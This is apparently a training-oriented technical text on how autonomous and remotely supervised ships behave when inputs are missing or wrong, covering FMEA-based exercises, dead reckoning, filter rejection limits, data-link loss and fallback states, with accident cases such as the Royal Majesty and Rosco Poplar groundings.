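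Commands can conflict even when each makes sense. A protection system may cut power to a thruster to save its motor just as the ship needs full thrust for an avoiding turn. A controller in the wrong state may also ignore a valid order. IMO expects the navigation system to coordinate with other systems to prevent conflicts, but the operator should still know which command takes priority. The sign of either problem is a difference between the order shown on the display and what the ship is doing.

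A related problem is that the ship can be in a mode nobody intended it to be in. RBAT's example chain includes an autopilot mode in which the operator chooses heading and speed, and designers may provide it for when collision avoidance has a technical problem. If the ship is in this mode unintentionally, an operator who thinks collision avoidance is still working will wait for the ship to turn by itself, which it won't do. Because no part has failed, there is no fault to trigger an alarm.

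When software freezes completely, a separate timer can detect this and restart the computer. Partial failures are harder to detect. One task may overwrite another's memory, or use so much processing time that the fault checks run late. Software in the centre can also freeze, including the chart display the operator uses to supervise the ship.

A loss of power or steering usually triggers an alarm, and a well-equipped ship may handle much of it on its own. The SAFEMASS ships could sail with only one of their two main thrusters and one of their four main generators working. But in a total blackout, the operator has to know what the emergency supply keeps running, for how long, and what position the rudder or thrusters will be left in.

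The shore centre can fail through a power cut, a lost data link or a software fault, or because nobody is at the desk. Øie and colleagues considered operators far more likely to leave the desk for a toilet or lunch break than for an evacuation, unless the owner has rules about leaving it. They suggest, among other things, training the engine operator to supervise navigation for a while and adding a button that puts the whole fleet into a fallback state. The button could help in an evacuation, but it would send the same order to ships in open water and ships in narrow channels, so operators need to know how each ship would respond.

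Finally, one cause can disable several systems. Two controllers running the same software will probably react to an unexpected input in the same way, so the backup may fail along with the main unit. A flood of messages on the ship's network could block both the autonomous system and the operator's joystick. The trainer should look for backups that share power, software or a network with the system they replace. These shared failures make valuable exercises because the operator's usual next step, switching to the backup, does not work.

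### Turning one row into a training objective

Suppose the cargo ship has two compasses, and its software raises an alert only if they differ by more than five degrees. The one in use reads two degrees high. The FMEA row might list only "heading error, reduced navigation accuracy", but the trainer's version needs more detail.

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A technician refits a satellite compass slightly out of line with the hull. It reads 092 degrees when the ship is heading 090. |
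| System reaction | The track controller uses the GNSS position to keep the ship on its planned line, which hides the error. If the ship switches to steering by heading, an order of 090 takes it along 088, about 65 metres further off its line with every nautical mile. |
| What the screen shows | No alert. The heading reads 092 but the ship's course over the ground is 090. The radar coastline sits two degrees clockwise of the charted one. Another vessel's radar echo and AIS symbol are about 260 metres apart at 4 miles and 65 metres apart at 1 mile. |
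| Type | Silent |
| Operator action | Compare the two compasses, then check both against a charted landmark on camera or radar. Select the good compass, confirm that the radar and chart now line up, and report the fault. |
| Training objective | With no alert and no warning from the instructor, notice the mismatch, identify the compass as the cause, and restore a correct heading within ten minutes. |

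A difference between heading and course is weak evidence of a heading error by itself, because a current across the track also causes one. But a current does not rotate the radar picture, so an operator can tell the two apart by checking whether the coastline on the radar is rotated relative to the chart. A trainee who has learned only to compare heading with course may mistake the error for a current.

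While the track controller is running, the ship stays on its line despite the fault in this row. If the operator senses that something is wrong and takes over by ordering a heading of 090, the ship starts to drift to port. The exercise should include that takeover, because this sensible reaction makes the fault more dangerous.

The ten-minute limit should be set according to the ship's surroundings. If a shoal lies 200 metres to port of the track, a ship steering by heading will drift that far sideways in about 3 miles, or 18 minutes at 10 knots, so a ten-minute limit leaves time to turn back. In a narrow channel, the limit would have to be much shorter.

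The trainer should fill in the system reaction and what the screen shows from a test on the real software or an accurate simulator, not from an engineer's memory of how the system should behave. Operators often need to know where the actual behavior differs from the intended behavior. If nobody knows how the ship responds to a failure, the owner should test it before anyone writes the exercise.

### Choosing rows when time is short

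A complete analysis can have hundreds of rows, and no course can cover them all. Many FMEAs rank failures by a risk priority number. Engineers commonly calculate it by scoring how severe a failure is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, each from 1 to 10, and multiplying the scores. The ranking can mislead a trainer. A frequent sensor dropout that the software handles might score 4 × 7 × 6, or 168, while a rare, silent compass error near rocks might score 10 × 2 × 8, or 160. The dropout ranks higher, although the operator has little to do about it.

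RBAT ranks each scenario by how severe the outcome could be, how strong the safeguards are, and how much of the time the ship is exposed to the danger, rather than by a guess at how often software will fail. Exposure is "low" if it is below 1% of operating time in the relevant phase of the voyage and "high" if it is above 10%. Severity can depend on the ship's speed and what it hits. In one of RBAT's examples, a 5-knot speed limit means that a collision with another ship is no longer expected to kill anyone, but hitting a small boat could still cause several deaths.

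For training, the most useful question is whether the ship's safety depends on the operator in that row. If the risk assessment counts the operator as a safeguard, the row should go near the top. Among those rows, silent failures and failures that leave little time should come first. For the cargo ship, the result might look like this:

| Failure | Type | What depends on the operator | Training |
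|---|---|---|---|
| Compass two degrees out | Silent | Noticing it at all | Several unannounced simulator exercises |
| No safe route in traffic | Handed to the operator | Avoiding the collision | Simulator practice until the response is quick |
| Blackout near the shore | Handed to the operator | Restoring power or anchoring in time | Simulator practice with the ship's checklist |
| Data link lost, ship enters its fallback state | Handled by the system | Warning others and recovering the ship | One full exercise |
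| One of two radars stops | Handled by the system | Knowing the new limits | Classroom, with a short test |

Rows with the same signs and the same response can share an exercise. Failures that training cannot address should go back to the designers. For example, if the ship will hit something 40 seconds after the alert, and a well-trained operator needs 90 seconds to understand the situation and act, more training will not prevent the collision. Kvinnesland and colleagues likewise warn that good training and procedures should not excuse a poor design solution at an earlier stage.

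An hour or two of training is also worth reserving for a failure that is not on the list. Systemic failures come partly from interactions the analysts did not foresee, so operators will sometimes meet a problem that has no row or checklist.

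## Teaching what the ship does when an input is missing

Many rows on the trainer's list start with an input that stops arriving, for example because a receiver has no satellites, a compass has no power or a camera cable is broken. Software can detect missing data more reliably than wrong data, but the ship's reaction often keeps the screen looking normal, and it only works for a limited time. The operator has to know what the software is using in place of the missing data and how long that substitute will be good enough.

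### What software can do without an input

If the compass on the eastbound cargo ship stops sending data, the software could hold the last value. If that value was 090 and the ordered heading is also 090, the heading controller calculates zero error and does not move the rudder while the wind turns the ship. Holding the value for a second or two is reasonable to bridge a gap between messages, but holding it much longer is dangerous.

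The software could also extrapolate, which means projecting the value forward from its last rate of change. A ship turning at 20 degrees a minute will probably have turned another 10 degrees after half a minute, unless the turn has ended.

Switching to the second compass is usually better, but if the two read differently, the switch could move the rudder suddenly. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007), which covers equipment that combines navigation functions on a ship's bridge, rules out sudden changes in control commands when a sensor fails or changes. It also calls for backups for position, heading, speed, radar and the chart database.

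If there is no backup, the ship may drop to a simpler mode that does not need the input. Without a position, for example, the track controller cannot keep the ship on a line, but the heading controller can still hold a heading of 090. Otherwise the ship may enter a fallback state, or the software may stop the function and leave the rest to the operator. The ship keeps moving after a function stops, and a steering controller that shuts down in the middle of a turn may leave the rudder where it was.

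Real systems often use several of these reactions in turn. The cargo ship might extrapolate for two seconds, switch compasses, and enter a fallback state if the second compass has also failed. A trainer can draw a timeline of these reactions for each input, using times measured in software tests, and ask trainees to predict what the screen will show after ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes.

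### The signals that reveal missing data

The simplest way to detect a missing input is a timeout. If a receiver normally reports every second, the software might treat it as lost after three seconds without a message. A timeout does not catch a device that keeps sending messages without useful data, so many messages also carry a validity flag, which the sender sets to "valid" or "invalid". Some devices leave the data field blank instead, so the receiving software has to check for both invalid flags and blank fields.

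A watchdog timer monitors the software, which has to reset the timer at regular intervals. If the resets stop, the timer restarts the computer or switches to a backup. The watchdog can fail to detect a stalled navigation calculation if the part of the program that resets the timer is still running.

Under the 2007 standard, equipment should not use data that fails a validity check. If data in use becomes invalid or unavailable, the bridge team should get a warning. IMO ranks warnings below alarms and uses them for conditions that are not yet hazardous but may become so. An operator who expects an alarm when GNSS fails may treat the warning as minor while the position error grows. If the data is not in use, the standard requires only a caution, the lowest rank, so an operator who ignores cautions may not notice for hours that the backup compass has failed.

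### How quickly a position goes bad without GNSS

When the receiver gets no satellite signals, most systems switch to dead reckoning. They start from the last good position and add the distance and direction travelled, using the speed log and the compass. The 2007 standard calls for dead reckoning to fill such gaps for automatic control "as far as practicable", but it sets no time limit, so the owner has to work one out.

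At 12 knots, a ship covers 3,704 metres in ten minutes. If the compass is two degrees out, the ship will then be 3,704 × sin 2°, or about 130 metres, to one side of its calculated position. With an accurate compass but software that leaves out a 1-knot current across the track, the error is about 310 metres. If both errors are in the same direction, the ship is about 440 metres off after ten minutes. It would reach a shoal 200 metres from its track in under five minutes.

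Operators can estimate the position error in their heads. Each degree of heading error adds about 30 metres per nautical mile travelled, and each knot of unknown current adds about 30 metres per minute.

The software usually makes its own estimate of the error. Many systems calculate position with a Kalman filter, a program that combines a prediction with each new measurement and keeps track of its own uncertainty. Satellite fixes hold the uncertainty down, and without them it grows. In a simplified form, for one direction only:

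σ²(t) = σₚ² + σᵥ²t² + qt³/3

Here σₚ is the uncertainty in position when the fixes stop, σᵥ is the uncertainty in the ship's sideways speed, and q describes how quickly that speed might change. Suppose σₚ is 5 metres, σᵥ is 0.25 metres per second (about half a knot) and q is 0.0001 m²/s³. The position uncertainty σ is then about 16 metres after one minute, 81 after five and 172 after ten. The ship has about a 95% chance of being within 2σ of its estimated position, so after six minutes it could plausibly be 200 metres away from it.

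These figures depend on the assumptions. If the designers set σᵥ to 0.05 metres per second, the filter's uncertainty is only 90 metres after ten minutes, but an unexpected 1-knot current would have moved the ship more than three times that far. A filter that estimated the current before GNSS failed can keep allowing for it, which helps until the tide turns or the ship rounds a headland.

The ship's symbol may keep moving smoothly along the planned line on the operator's chart. A growing circle around the symbol would show the uncertainty in the ship's position, but not every display has one. Near a coast, the operator can limit the error by measuring radar distances to charted landmarks.

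### The Royal Majesty

In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty sailed on dead reckoning for more than 33 hours without anyone on the bridge noticing. It then ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard were hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

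About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, its GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning. The NTSB found that the antenna cable had come apart at its connection.

The receiver did signal the change. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent two months after the accident, describes the signals:

- The receiver chirped for less than a second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen. But it was on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet behind the navigation console.
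- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.
- It changed the validity flag on its position data to "invalid", but the autopilot's software did not check the flag.

As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, so the two positions matched almost exactly while wind and current pushed the ship west at an average of only about half a knot.

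The two manufacturers had different ideas of how a receiver should report that it had no satellites. The autopilot's maker expected blank fields, no transmission or a position that stopped changing. The receiver's maker designed it to keep sending calculated positions, still labelled as GPS, and relied on the flag to signal the loss. The NTSB concluded that the receiver should have identified itself as an integrated instrument and reported which mode it was in. After the accident, the owner fitted a receiver that cannot do dead reckoning and blanks its position when it loses the satellites, which should trigger the autopilot's alarm immediately.

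The officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS receiver, so the plots repeated its error. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate radio positioning system, which showed the correct position when the officers checked it after the grounding. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and accepted it without a visual check. It was probably another buoy about 15 miles away. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the master he had. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

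The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training covering the bridge systems and his other duties. There was no curriculum, checklist or exam. The autopilot's maker offered classroom and simulator courses, but the company had not bought any and no international rule required it to. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the company's failure to train its officers adequately in the automated features.

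The 2007 standard would now rule out using the flagged positions, but only if every pair of devices interprets the flags in the same way. An owner who replaces one sensor can bring the mismatch back. On an uncrewed ship, nobody is aboard to hear a chirp or read a message on a receiver's own screen, so the trainer should find out which of these local signals are also sent ashore for each input. The trainer should also check whether any two positions that the operator compares depend on the same compass.

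### Input by input

The table shows typical reactions. The trainer should replace them with the results of tests on the actual ship.

| Missing input | How the loss shows up | What the software may do | What the operator sees | How long the result stays usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS | Invalid flag, blank position or timeout | Dead reckoning | A ship symbol that keeps moving, perhaps with a new mode label | Minutes near land, longer in open sea |
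| Heading | Timeout or heading-control alert | Use the second compass, or enter a fallback state | No heading line; radar picture no longer north-up | Seconds on a held value; much longer on a good backup |
| Radar | No sweeps, or a frozen-picture alert | Use the second radar, AIS and cameras; slow down | AIS symbols without echoes | Very briefly among vessels without AIS |
| AIS | All AIS symbols become outdated together | Continue with radar and cameras | Tracks without names | A long time in open water, less near bends and islands |
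| Cameras | Missing frames | Continue with radar and AIS | Blank or frozen video | Briefly among small craft |
| Depth | No echo from the seabed | Use charted depth and tide | Blank depth reading | As long as the position and chart are reliable |

If the compass fails and there is no backup, a standard ship's radar switches within a minute to a picture with the bow at the top, which rotates whenever the ship turns. ISO (2019), the international standards body, has a test for heading control systems in which a "Lost HDG control" alert escalates to the bridge watch alarm. On an uncrewed ship, that alarm has to sound ashore instead.

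A radar should raise an alert if its own picture freezes, but that alert doesn't cover a freeze in the fusion software or in the stream to the shore.

AIS needs different timeouts for different vessels because a large ship transmits every few seconds under way but only every three minutes at anchor. Many small craft do not transmit at all, so vessels may be nearby even when the AIS display is empty.

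A camera with salt on its lens can send every frame on time and still show nothing, so a timeout will not catch the problem. An echo sounder often loses the seabed in deep water even when it is working properly. If the software treats the missing reading as zero depth, it raises a false alarm, but if it holds the last depth, it can hide a shoal. Charted depth is a good substitute only while the ship's position is right, so losing GNSS makes it less reliable too.

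Sometimes the sensors work but a single vessel disappears, perhaps behind heavy rain. The tracking software then extrapolates from the vessel's last known position and velocity. In the earlier example, the other vessel was moving north at 6 knots, so after three minutes the software has moved its symbol about 560 metres north. If the vessel turned 30 degrees just as its echo vanished, it is about 290 metres from the symbol. If it stopped, the error is the full 560 metres. The software also has to search a wider area for the echo as time passes, so it may pick up a buoy or another ship by mistake.

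The software eventually stops extrapolating and deletes the track, which can be more dangerous than a poor extrapolation. Suppose the cargo ship has turned to starboard to pass behind the other vessel. Once the track is gone, the planner has no vessel to avoid and may turn the ship back towards the other vessel. Operators should be able to tell an extrapolated track from a measured one on the display. When a track disappears, they should assume the vessel is still there until they have a reason to think otherwise.

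### When the ship and the operator lose the data link

When the data link fails, the ship and the operator can each lose an input. Under chapter 17 of IMO's MASS Code, the owner should set connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation, monitor whether the link meets them, and plan for poor performance or disconnection. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, such as the loss of one satellite terminal. A total loss of connection therefore usually means two failures or a shared cause. GNSS jamming can be a shared cause because many satellite terminals use a GNSS position to aim their antennas.

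A trainer can look for the ship's details in the certificates. The record attached to the centre's certificate has a space for the link's bandwidth, delay and reliability. The ship's record should list its fallback states, the conditions for entering each one and, if there are several states, the order in which the ship uses them.

Delay makes manual steering harder. A geostationary satellite adds about a quarter of a second each way, and video processing can add more. Suppose the picture is two seconds old, an order takes a second to arrive, and the ship is turning at one degree per second. By the time the rudder moves, the ship has turned three degrees further than the operator saw. Operators who react to the old picture tend to overcorrect, so they should make a small change and wait to see its effect. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*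 (2026) describes adjusting a remotely driven road vehicle's speed to network performance. A ship's envelope could similarly include a lower speed limit in harbour when the delay increases.

If the owner has given video low priority, the operator may see a frozen camera picture next to a live chart when the link's capacity drops. A frozen picture of an empty sea looks much like a live one. A timestamp that the ship puts on every frame helps, but a clock added ashore keeps running over a frozen picture. Each type of data needs its own indication of age, because the video can be old even when an alarm has just arrived.

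The link can also fail in only one direction. If orders stop reaching the ship, the operator's screen still looks normal. The display should show whether the ship has received each order, not just that the centre has sent it.

Designers can use a "heartbeat" to detect a lost link. The centre sends a short message at regular intervals, and each one restarts a timer on the ship. If the timer runs out, the ship treats the link as lost. IMO doesn't specify how long the timer should run, and published settings from working ships are hard to find, so the trainer has to get the figure from the builder and confirm it in a test. At 12 knots, a ship travels about 60 metres before a 10-second timer runs out, 370 metres with a one-minute timer and a nautical mile with a five-minute timer. But if the timer is too short, the ship reacts to every brief dropout, and other mariners find it hard to predict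 a ship that keeps slowing down and speeding up.

A staged response is a reasonable compromise. The cargo ship might try its backup link after 5 seconds, slow down after one minute and enter a fallback state after three. The operator has to know these settings because, without data from the ship, they must use dead reckoning to give the coastguard and nearby ships a useful position. After ten minutes, the ship would be 2 miles past its last reported position if it had continued at 12 knots, but only about 0.8 miles past it if it had slowed to 4 knots after the first minute and held that speed.

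Orders can also queue up during an outage. A rudder order that arrives two minutes late could steer the ship into danger, so each order should have an expiry time.

Security incidents need a different response, because a working link to a compromised centre is dangerous. IMO calls for a separate way to shut down communications and control in this case. The ship then enters a fallback state, or control passes to another location. Operators need to learn not to try to reconnect until someone has confirmed that the centre is secure.

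### Choosing what the ship does without the link

IMO requires a fallback state after link loss only "when necessary". A ship whose envelope allows it to sail unsupervised for a while may simply continue. The main choices each suit different places:

| Choice | Where it fits | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Open water with little traffic | A reliable position, thrusters and power | Blocking a channel, or drifting if GNSS has failed too |
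| Continue | A narrow channel, until there is room to stop | A healthy autonomy stack and an envelope that allows it | Carrying an undetected fault further |
| Slow down | Open water, while the link may still return | Enough speed to steer | Confusing a vessel that expects the ship to keep its speed |
| Anchor | Shallow water away from traffic | Suitable depth and seabed, working anchor gear, no cables below | Dragging the anchor or swinging into other ships |

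*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that a remotely driven road vehicle that brakes suddenly when it loses its connection may cause a collision, because a driver following closely cannot anticipate the braking. Ships slow down more gradually and rarely follow so closely, but stopping can still be dangerous in a narrow channel, where a large ship following behind may need a mile to stop and have no room to turn.

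*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) uses automated docking to show that both pausing and continuing can cause problems when communication fails. A system that pauses causes congestion and wastes fuel, while one that rigidly follows its schedule ignores worsening weather or an emergency. The paper suggests AI that takes over temporarily and signals how uncertain it is, but presents this as a direction for research rather than a tested design.

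*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes that ships use a model that interprets images to suggest one cautious manoeuvre, or none, for the time between an alert and the operator's override. This could help an operator who is short of time, but if the ship loses its link to the operator, the override may never come. The ship then needs a state it can stay in safely for hours.

The MASS Code calls for a risk assessment of every fallback state and, depending on the result, more than one independent state available at any time. Fallback states can seem more independent than they are. For example, holding position and choosing a place to anchor may both rely on GNSS, so if jamming has cut the link, neither may work. The trainer should cross out every state on the ship's list that needs the failed input. If none remain, the designers need to solve the problem.

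Operators can do little to change the ship's fallback once the link is lost, so they should practise choosing it beforehand. In one useful exercise, the instructor marks several points along the ship's usual route, and trainees work out what the ship would do if it lost the link at each one. They may find a stretch where the ship would anchor over a cable or stop in a traffic lane. Before entering that stretch, the operator should check the link and change the fallback setting if the ship allows it. If the link is already getting worse, the operator should keep the ship outside the stretch and wait.

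## Teaching what the ship does when an input is wrong

Timeouts and validity checks that catch a missing input can miss a wrong one, and the software uses the wrong value if it is believable. The software's estimate of its own uncertainty stays small because it is based on the sensor's normal accuracy. The chart may then show the ship on its planned track while the ship is actually heading for a reef.

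The bulk carrier Rosco Poplar nearly ran aground on the Great Barrier Reef in May 2022 after one of its three GPS receivers began to give a wrong position, probably because of an antenna fault. The receiver still indicated that its accuracy was within limits. It fed both electronic chart displays, both radars and the AIS, so the displays matched and no alarm sounded. The pilot then noticed that a navigation light was showing red, which marks unsafe water, and ordered a turn. About two minutes later, the displayed position jumped 1.7 kilometres, to a point 185 metres from the beacon on Bond Reef. Ships normally pass about 1,500 metres from the beacon, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024).

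### How the software checks its data

The simplest defence is a range check, which rejects impossible values such as a heading of 412 degrees. A rate check rejects impossible changes. Rosco Poplar's displayed position jumped 1.7 kilometres, which would have meant a speed of 55 knots if the ship had covered that distance in a minute. But the jump returned the display to the correct position. A rate check alone would have rejected the right position and kept the wrong one, so an operator who sees a jump should doubt both the position before it and the one after it.

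Neither check detects a compass that reads two degrees high, because 092 is as valid a heading as 090. To catch such errors, the software has to cross-check sensors, for example by comparing two compasses, or the measured depth with the depth on the chart. A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault.

When three sensors measure the same thing, the software can vote on which reading to use. If three compasses read 090, 091 and 097, it can use the middle value or drop the one that disagrees. Averaging them would give almost 093, because the bad reading would still count. Voting depends on the sensors failing independently. If two GNSS receivers pick up the same false signal, the software will use their false position instead of a correct one from radar.

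The ship Rosco Poplar had three receivers, but a selector switch passed on data from only one at a time. The unit that distributed the data had two input ports, and both carried the same signal. A trainer who counted receivers on an equipment list would have overestimated the ship's protection, which has to be judged from the wiring diagram.

### The rejection limit, and errors that stay below it

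Many navigation filters also compare each new reading with a prediction. The filter works out where the ship should be from its last estimate and its motion, and rejects a reading that is too far away. In one direction, the filter accepts a reading if

|z − ẑ| ≤ k√(σₚ² + σₘ²)

Here z is the new reading, ẑ is the prediction, σₚ is the uncertainty of the prediction, σₘ is the sensor's expected error, and k is a number the designers choose, often about 3. If σₚ is 8 metres, σₘ is 6 metres and k is 3, the limit is 30 metres. When the filter tests several quantities together, it checks whether νᵀS⁻¹ν ≤ γ, where ν is the list of differences between the readings and predictions, S describes their expected spread and γ is the limit.

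With a 30-metre limit, the filter rejects a position that suddenly jumps 200 metres. Suppose instead that the false position drifts away from the true one by 1 metre every second, and the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of each discrepancy. After the first second, the discrepancy is 1 metre and the filter moves its estimate by 0.2 metres. The discrepancy grows to 1.8 metres in the next second, then 2.4, and levels off at 5 metres, where the filter's correction of 1 metre per second matches the drift. Because the discrepancy never exceeds 5 metres, the filter accepts every reading, and after ten minutes its position is about 600 metres wrong.

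The track controller makes a false position dangerous. If the false position drifts north, the controller steers south to keep the displayed position on the line, and after ten minutes the ship is about 600 metres south of it. At 12 knots, the ship has to point about 9 degrees to one side of the line, which on the screen looks like a 2-knot current across the track. An operator who knows that the predicted tidal current is half a knot has a reason to look further.

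Designers cannot solve this just by tightening the limit. The limit would have to be below 5 metres to catch the drift, and with the uncertainties above, more than half of all good readings would then fail the test. Averaging the discrepancies over a longer period can help because random errors largely cancel out while a steady drift doesn't. But some filters also estimate the water current, and these may gradually attribute the drift to it, so that the discrepancy almost disappears.

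The rejection limit also widens when the filter has no usable position. In the earlier dead-reckoning example, σ reached 81 metres after five minutes without satellites, which would put the limit at about 240 metres. The filter would then accept the 200-metre jump it had rejected before. Some systems also restart from the receiver's position after rejecting it for long enough. The operator should therefore check the first position after an outage against radar, even if the software has accepted it and cleared the alert.

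Rejecting bad data has its own risks. In October 2023, off southern Sweden, a software limitation changed the date in one of the ferry Marco Polo's GPS receivers to 5 March 2004. The chart display and radars rejected that receiver's position and lost their GPS input, and the chart display switched to dead reckoning. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) reports that the display then showed the ship drifting about two degrees to starboard when it was drifting two to three degrees to port. The officers acknowledged the alarms and carried on, and the ship ran aground about three hours later.

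For each input, the trainer should find out from the builder what limit a reading must cross before the ship rejects it, what the ship does after that and for how long, and whether the operator can see this happening. Trainees can then work through a sudden jump and a slow drift in the readings on paper before they face either in the simulator.

### Telling one wrong input from another

The operator can often identify the bad input by comparing the radar image, the chart and the AIS symbols. A heading error rotates the radar image. An error in the ship's own position shifts the whole image by the same amount. A fault in another vessel's AIS affects only that vessel's symbol.

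| What the operator sees | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The whole radar coastline is the same distance and direction from the charted one | The ship's own position is wrong |
| The radar coastline is rotated, with bigger gaps further away | The heading is wrong |
| The coastline fits, but one AIS symbol is away from its echo | That vessel's AIS data is wrong or old |
| Many AIS symbols jump or bunch together while the echoes move smoothly | GNSS interference in the area |
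| An echo copies the movements of a real vessel | A radar ghost |
| The coastline fits, but the measured depth does not match the chart | The chart, the tide or an echo sounder setting is wrong |
| The ship turns faster than its indicated rudder angle explains | The rudder measurement is wrong |

These signs can be small. On a radar screen where 6 miles take up 16 centimetres, a 200-metre position error moves the coastline by only 3 millimetres. With the range set to 1.5 miles, the same error moves it by more than a centimetre, so the operator should zoom in if land is close enough to appear at that range.

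**GNSS interference** can make a position jump, drift or freeze, and can also upset the clocks and AIS units that depend on the same signals. Large jumps are the easiest to notice. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) cites a report by the maritime data company Windward, which found that affected ships' positions jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres in early 2025. A slow drift is much harder to notice. Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam (*Future of Maritime Autonomy*) gave 60 navigation students a simulated passage off Land's End in which the GPS position moved 300 metres every two minutes. The students took eight minutes on average to notice, and by then the error was 1.2 kilometres. Even some who noticed within three minutes had trouble working out the direction of the error, although the radar image did not match the coastline. If the same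 drift were spread evenly over time, the filter in the example above would measure a discrepancy of only 12.5 metres.

A wrong position affects collision avoidance less than it affects grounding avoidance, because radar still correctly measures another ship's distance and relative motion. But when the software combines radar echoes with AIS positions, which the error has not shifted in the same way, it may create two tracks for one vessel, and the planner may turn the ship to avoid both.

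**False or stale AIS** can show a vessel where there is none, or show a real one in the wrong place. If a ferry is doing 15 knots, a 30-second-old report puts it about 230 metres from its current position. When an AIS symbol has no matching radar echo, the operator can look for the vessel on camera, but should not be quick to dismiss the symbol, because a small plastic boat may reflect very little radar. If AIS and another sensor show the vessel in different positions, the safest route keeps clear of both until the operator knows which is right.

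**Heading bias** is easiest to confuse with a drifting position because both can make the ship point to one side of its track. Operators can tell them apart with the coastline check from the compass exercise.

**Radar clutter** comes from waves and rain. The software may slow or turn the ship to avoid objects that do not exist, but strong filtering can remove a real kayak from the picture. A ghost is a false echo caused by an extra reflection. For example, if a ferry is half a mile off the beam, the radar signal may bounce back and forth between the two ships and produce more echoes at 1 and 1.5 miles on the same bearing. As the ferry approaches, the echo at 1 mile closes twice as fast as the ferry itself, and the planner might treat it as an urgent collision risk.

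### Charts, settings and commands

A ship can also accurately follow a faulty route. In September 2017, the Australian patrol vessel Roebuck Bay hit a charted reef when it was only 15 metres from its planned track, well within the 100-metre limit. Its GPS, radar and echo sounder all appeared to be working normally, according to ATSB's *Grounding of ABFC Roebuck Bay, on Henry Reef, Queensland*. Finding the error required checking the route against the chart, because comparing the position sensors would not have revealed it.

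Errors in the electronic route plan also preceded the 2021 grounding of the cargo ship Trinity Bay. The Maritime Executive's *Faulty Data and Reliance on ECS Result in Cargo Ship's Grounding* (2023) reports that the crew did not verify the plan or correct the route when they saw that they were passing closer to waypoints than expected. The chart itself can also be wrong. After the US Navy's Guardian ran onto Tubbataha Reef in the Philippines in 2013, a US mapping agency found that its digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place and said this might have been a factor, gCaptain reported.

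Ship settings deserve the same attention because every later calculation uses them. Suppose the water is 10.5 metres deep with the tide, and someone has entered a draught of 6.5 metres for a ship that draws 8.5. The planner calculates 4 metres of clearance when the ship has only 2. If the envelope requires 3, the planner will approve a route it should reject. A wrong antenna location causes a smaller error. Rosco Poplar's AIS was set up for a different antenna from the one in use, which put its position about 10 metres to one side. An error of that size hardly matters at sea but could be serious for a ship docking itself.

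A mistyped command usually passes a range check. An operator who means 090 but types 009 has entered a valid heading, and one who types a latitude of 56° 07.2′ instead of 56° 02.7′ has moved a waypoint 4.5 miles. A preview of the resulting track makes both mistakes obvious. The software can also check a new route against the chart, but the operator has to leave time for this. In December 2025, the chief mate of the cruise ship Coral Adventurer tried to load a modified route while approaching a harbour in Papua New Guinea, but the chart display would not load it until someone ran a safety check. While the mate dealt with this, the ship missed its first turn. It had more difficulties with the next turn and ran aground soon afterwards, according to ATSB (2026). That account is preliminary and does not settle the cause, but it is still a good reason to have operators check and load routes before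 they need them.

Feedback from the ship's own machinery can be wrong too. A steering controller compares the ordered rudder angle with the measured one, so if the measurement sticks at zero, the controller may keep ordering more rudder. In July 2025, a failure in the autopilot's rudder measurement locked both rudders of the Australian cargo ship Matthew Flinders III hard to port, and the crew could not at first find the cause (ATSB, *Steering failure involving Matthew Flinders III, 8 km north of Waterhouse Island*, 2026). Schuler (2026), in *ATSB*, traces the fault to a loose linkage. An operator ashore could check the indicated rudder angle against the ship's rate of turn, and against a camera view of the steering gear if there is one.

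### When the cameras miss an object or name it wrongly

A camera system usually draws a box around each object it detects, assigns a class such as "sailing boat" and gives a score between 0 and 1. The software discards detections below a threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more boats but also mistakes more wave crests for boats. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right unless tests in similar conditions have confirmed it. The system can give an unfamiliar object the wrong class and still assign a high score.

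Small objects are hard to identify at a distance, even in good weather. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a 5-metre boat one mile away is about five pixels across. The software may detect an object but have too little detail to tell a rowing boat from a buoy.

Fog reduces contrast until a boat and the sea behind it have nearly the same brightness. Low sun can turn a strip of the image white, hiding everything in it. Drops of rain or spray on the lens blur the same patch in every frame. At night, an ordinary camera mainly records lights, so an unlit boat can disappear and a ship's lights can blend into those of a town. A thermal camera helps in darkness but may show little in thick fog.

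An average test score can hide these weaknesses. Suppose a system detects 95% of small boats in clear weather and 60% in fog, and one in twenty test images shows fog. The supplier could truthfully report an overall rate of 93%, which is a poor guide to how the system performs in a foggy harbour. Owners should ask for separate results for each type of object, distance and condition, measured with the cameras the ship carries.

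If the system misses a boat in one frame, it tends to miss it in the next, because the fog, the boat and the software are the same. More frames therefore help less than they would if every miss were independent. In that case, a system that missed 40% of boats in each frame would miss a boat ten times in a row only about once in 10,000 tries.

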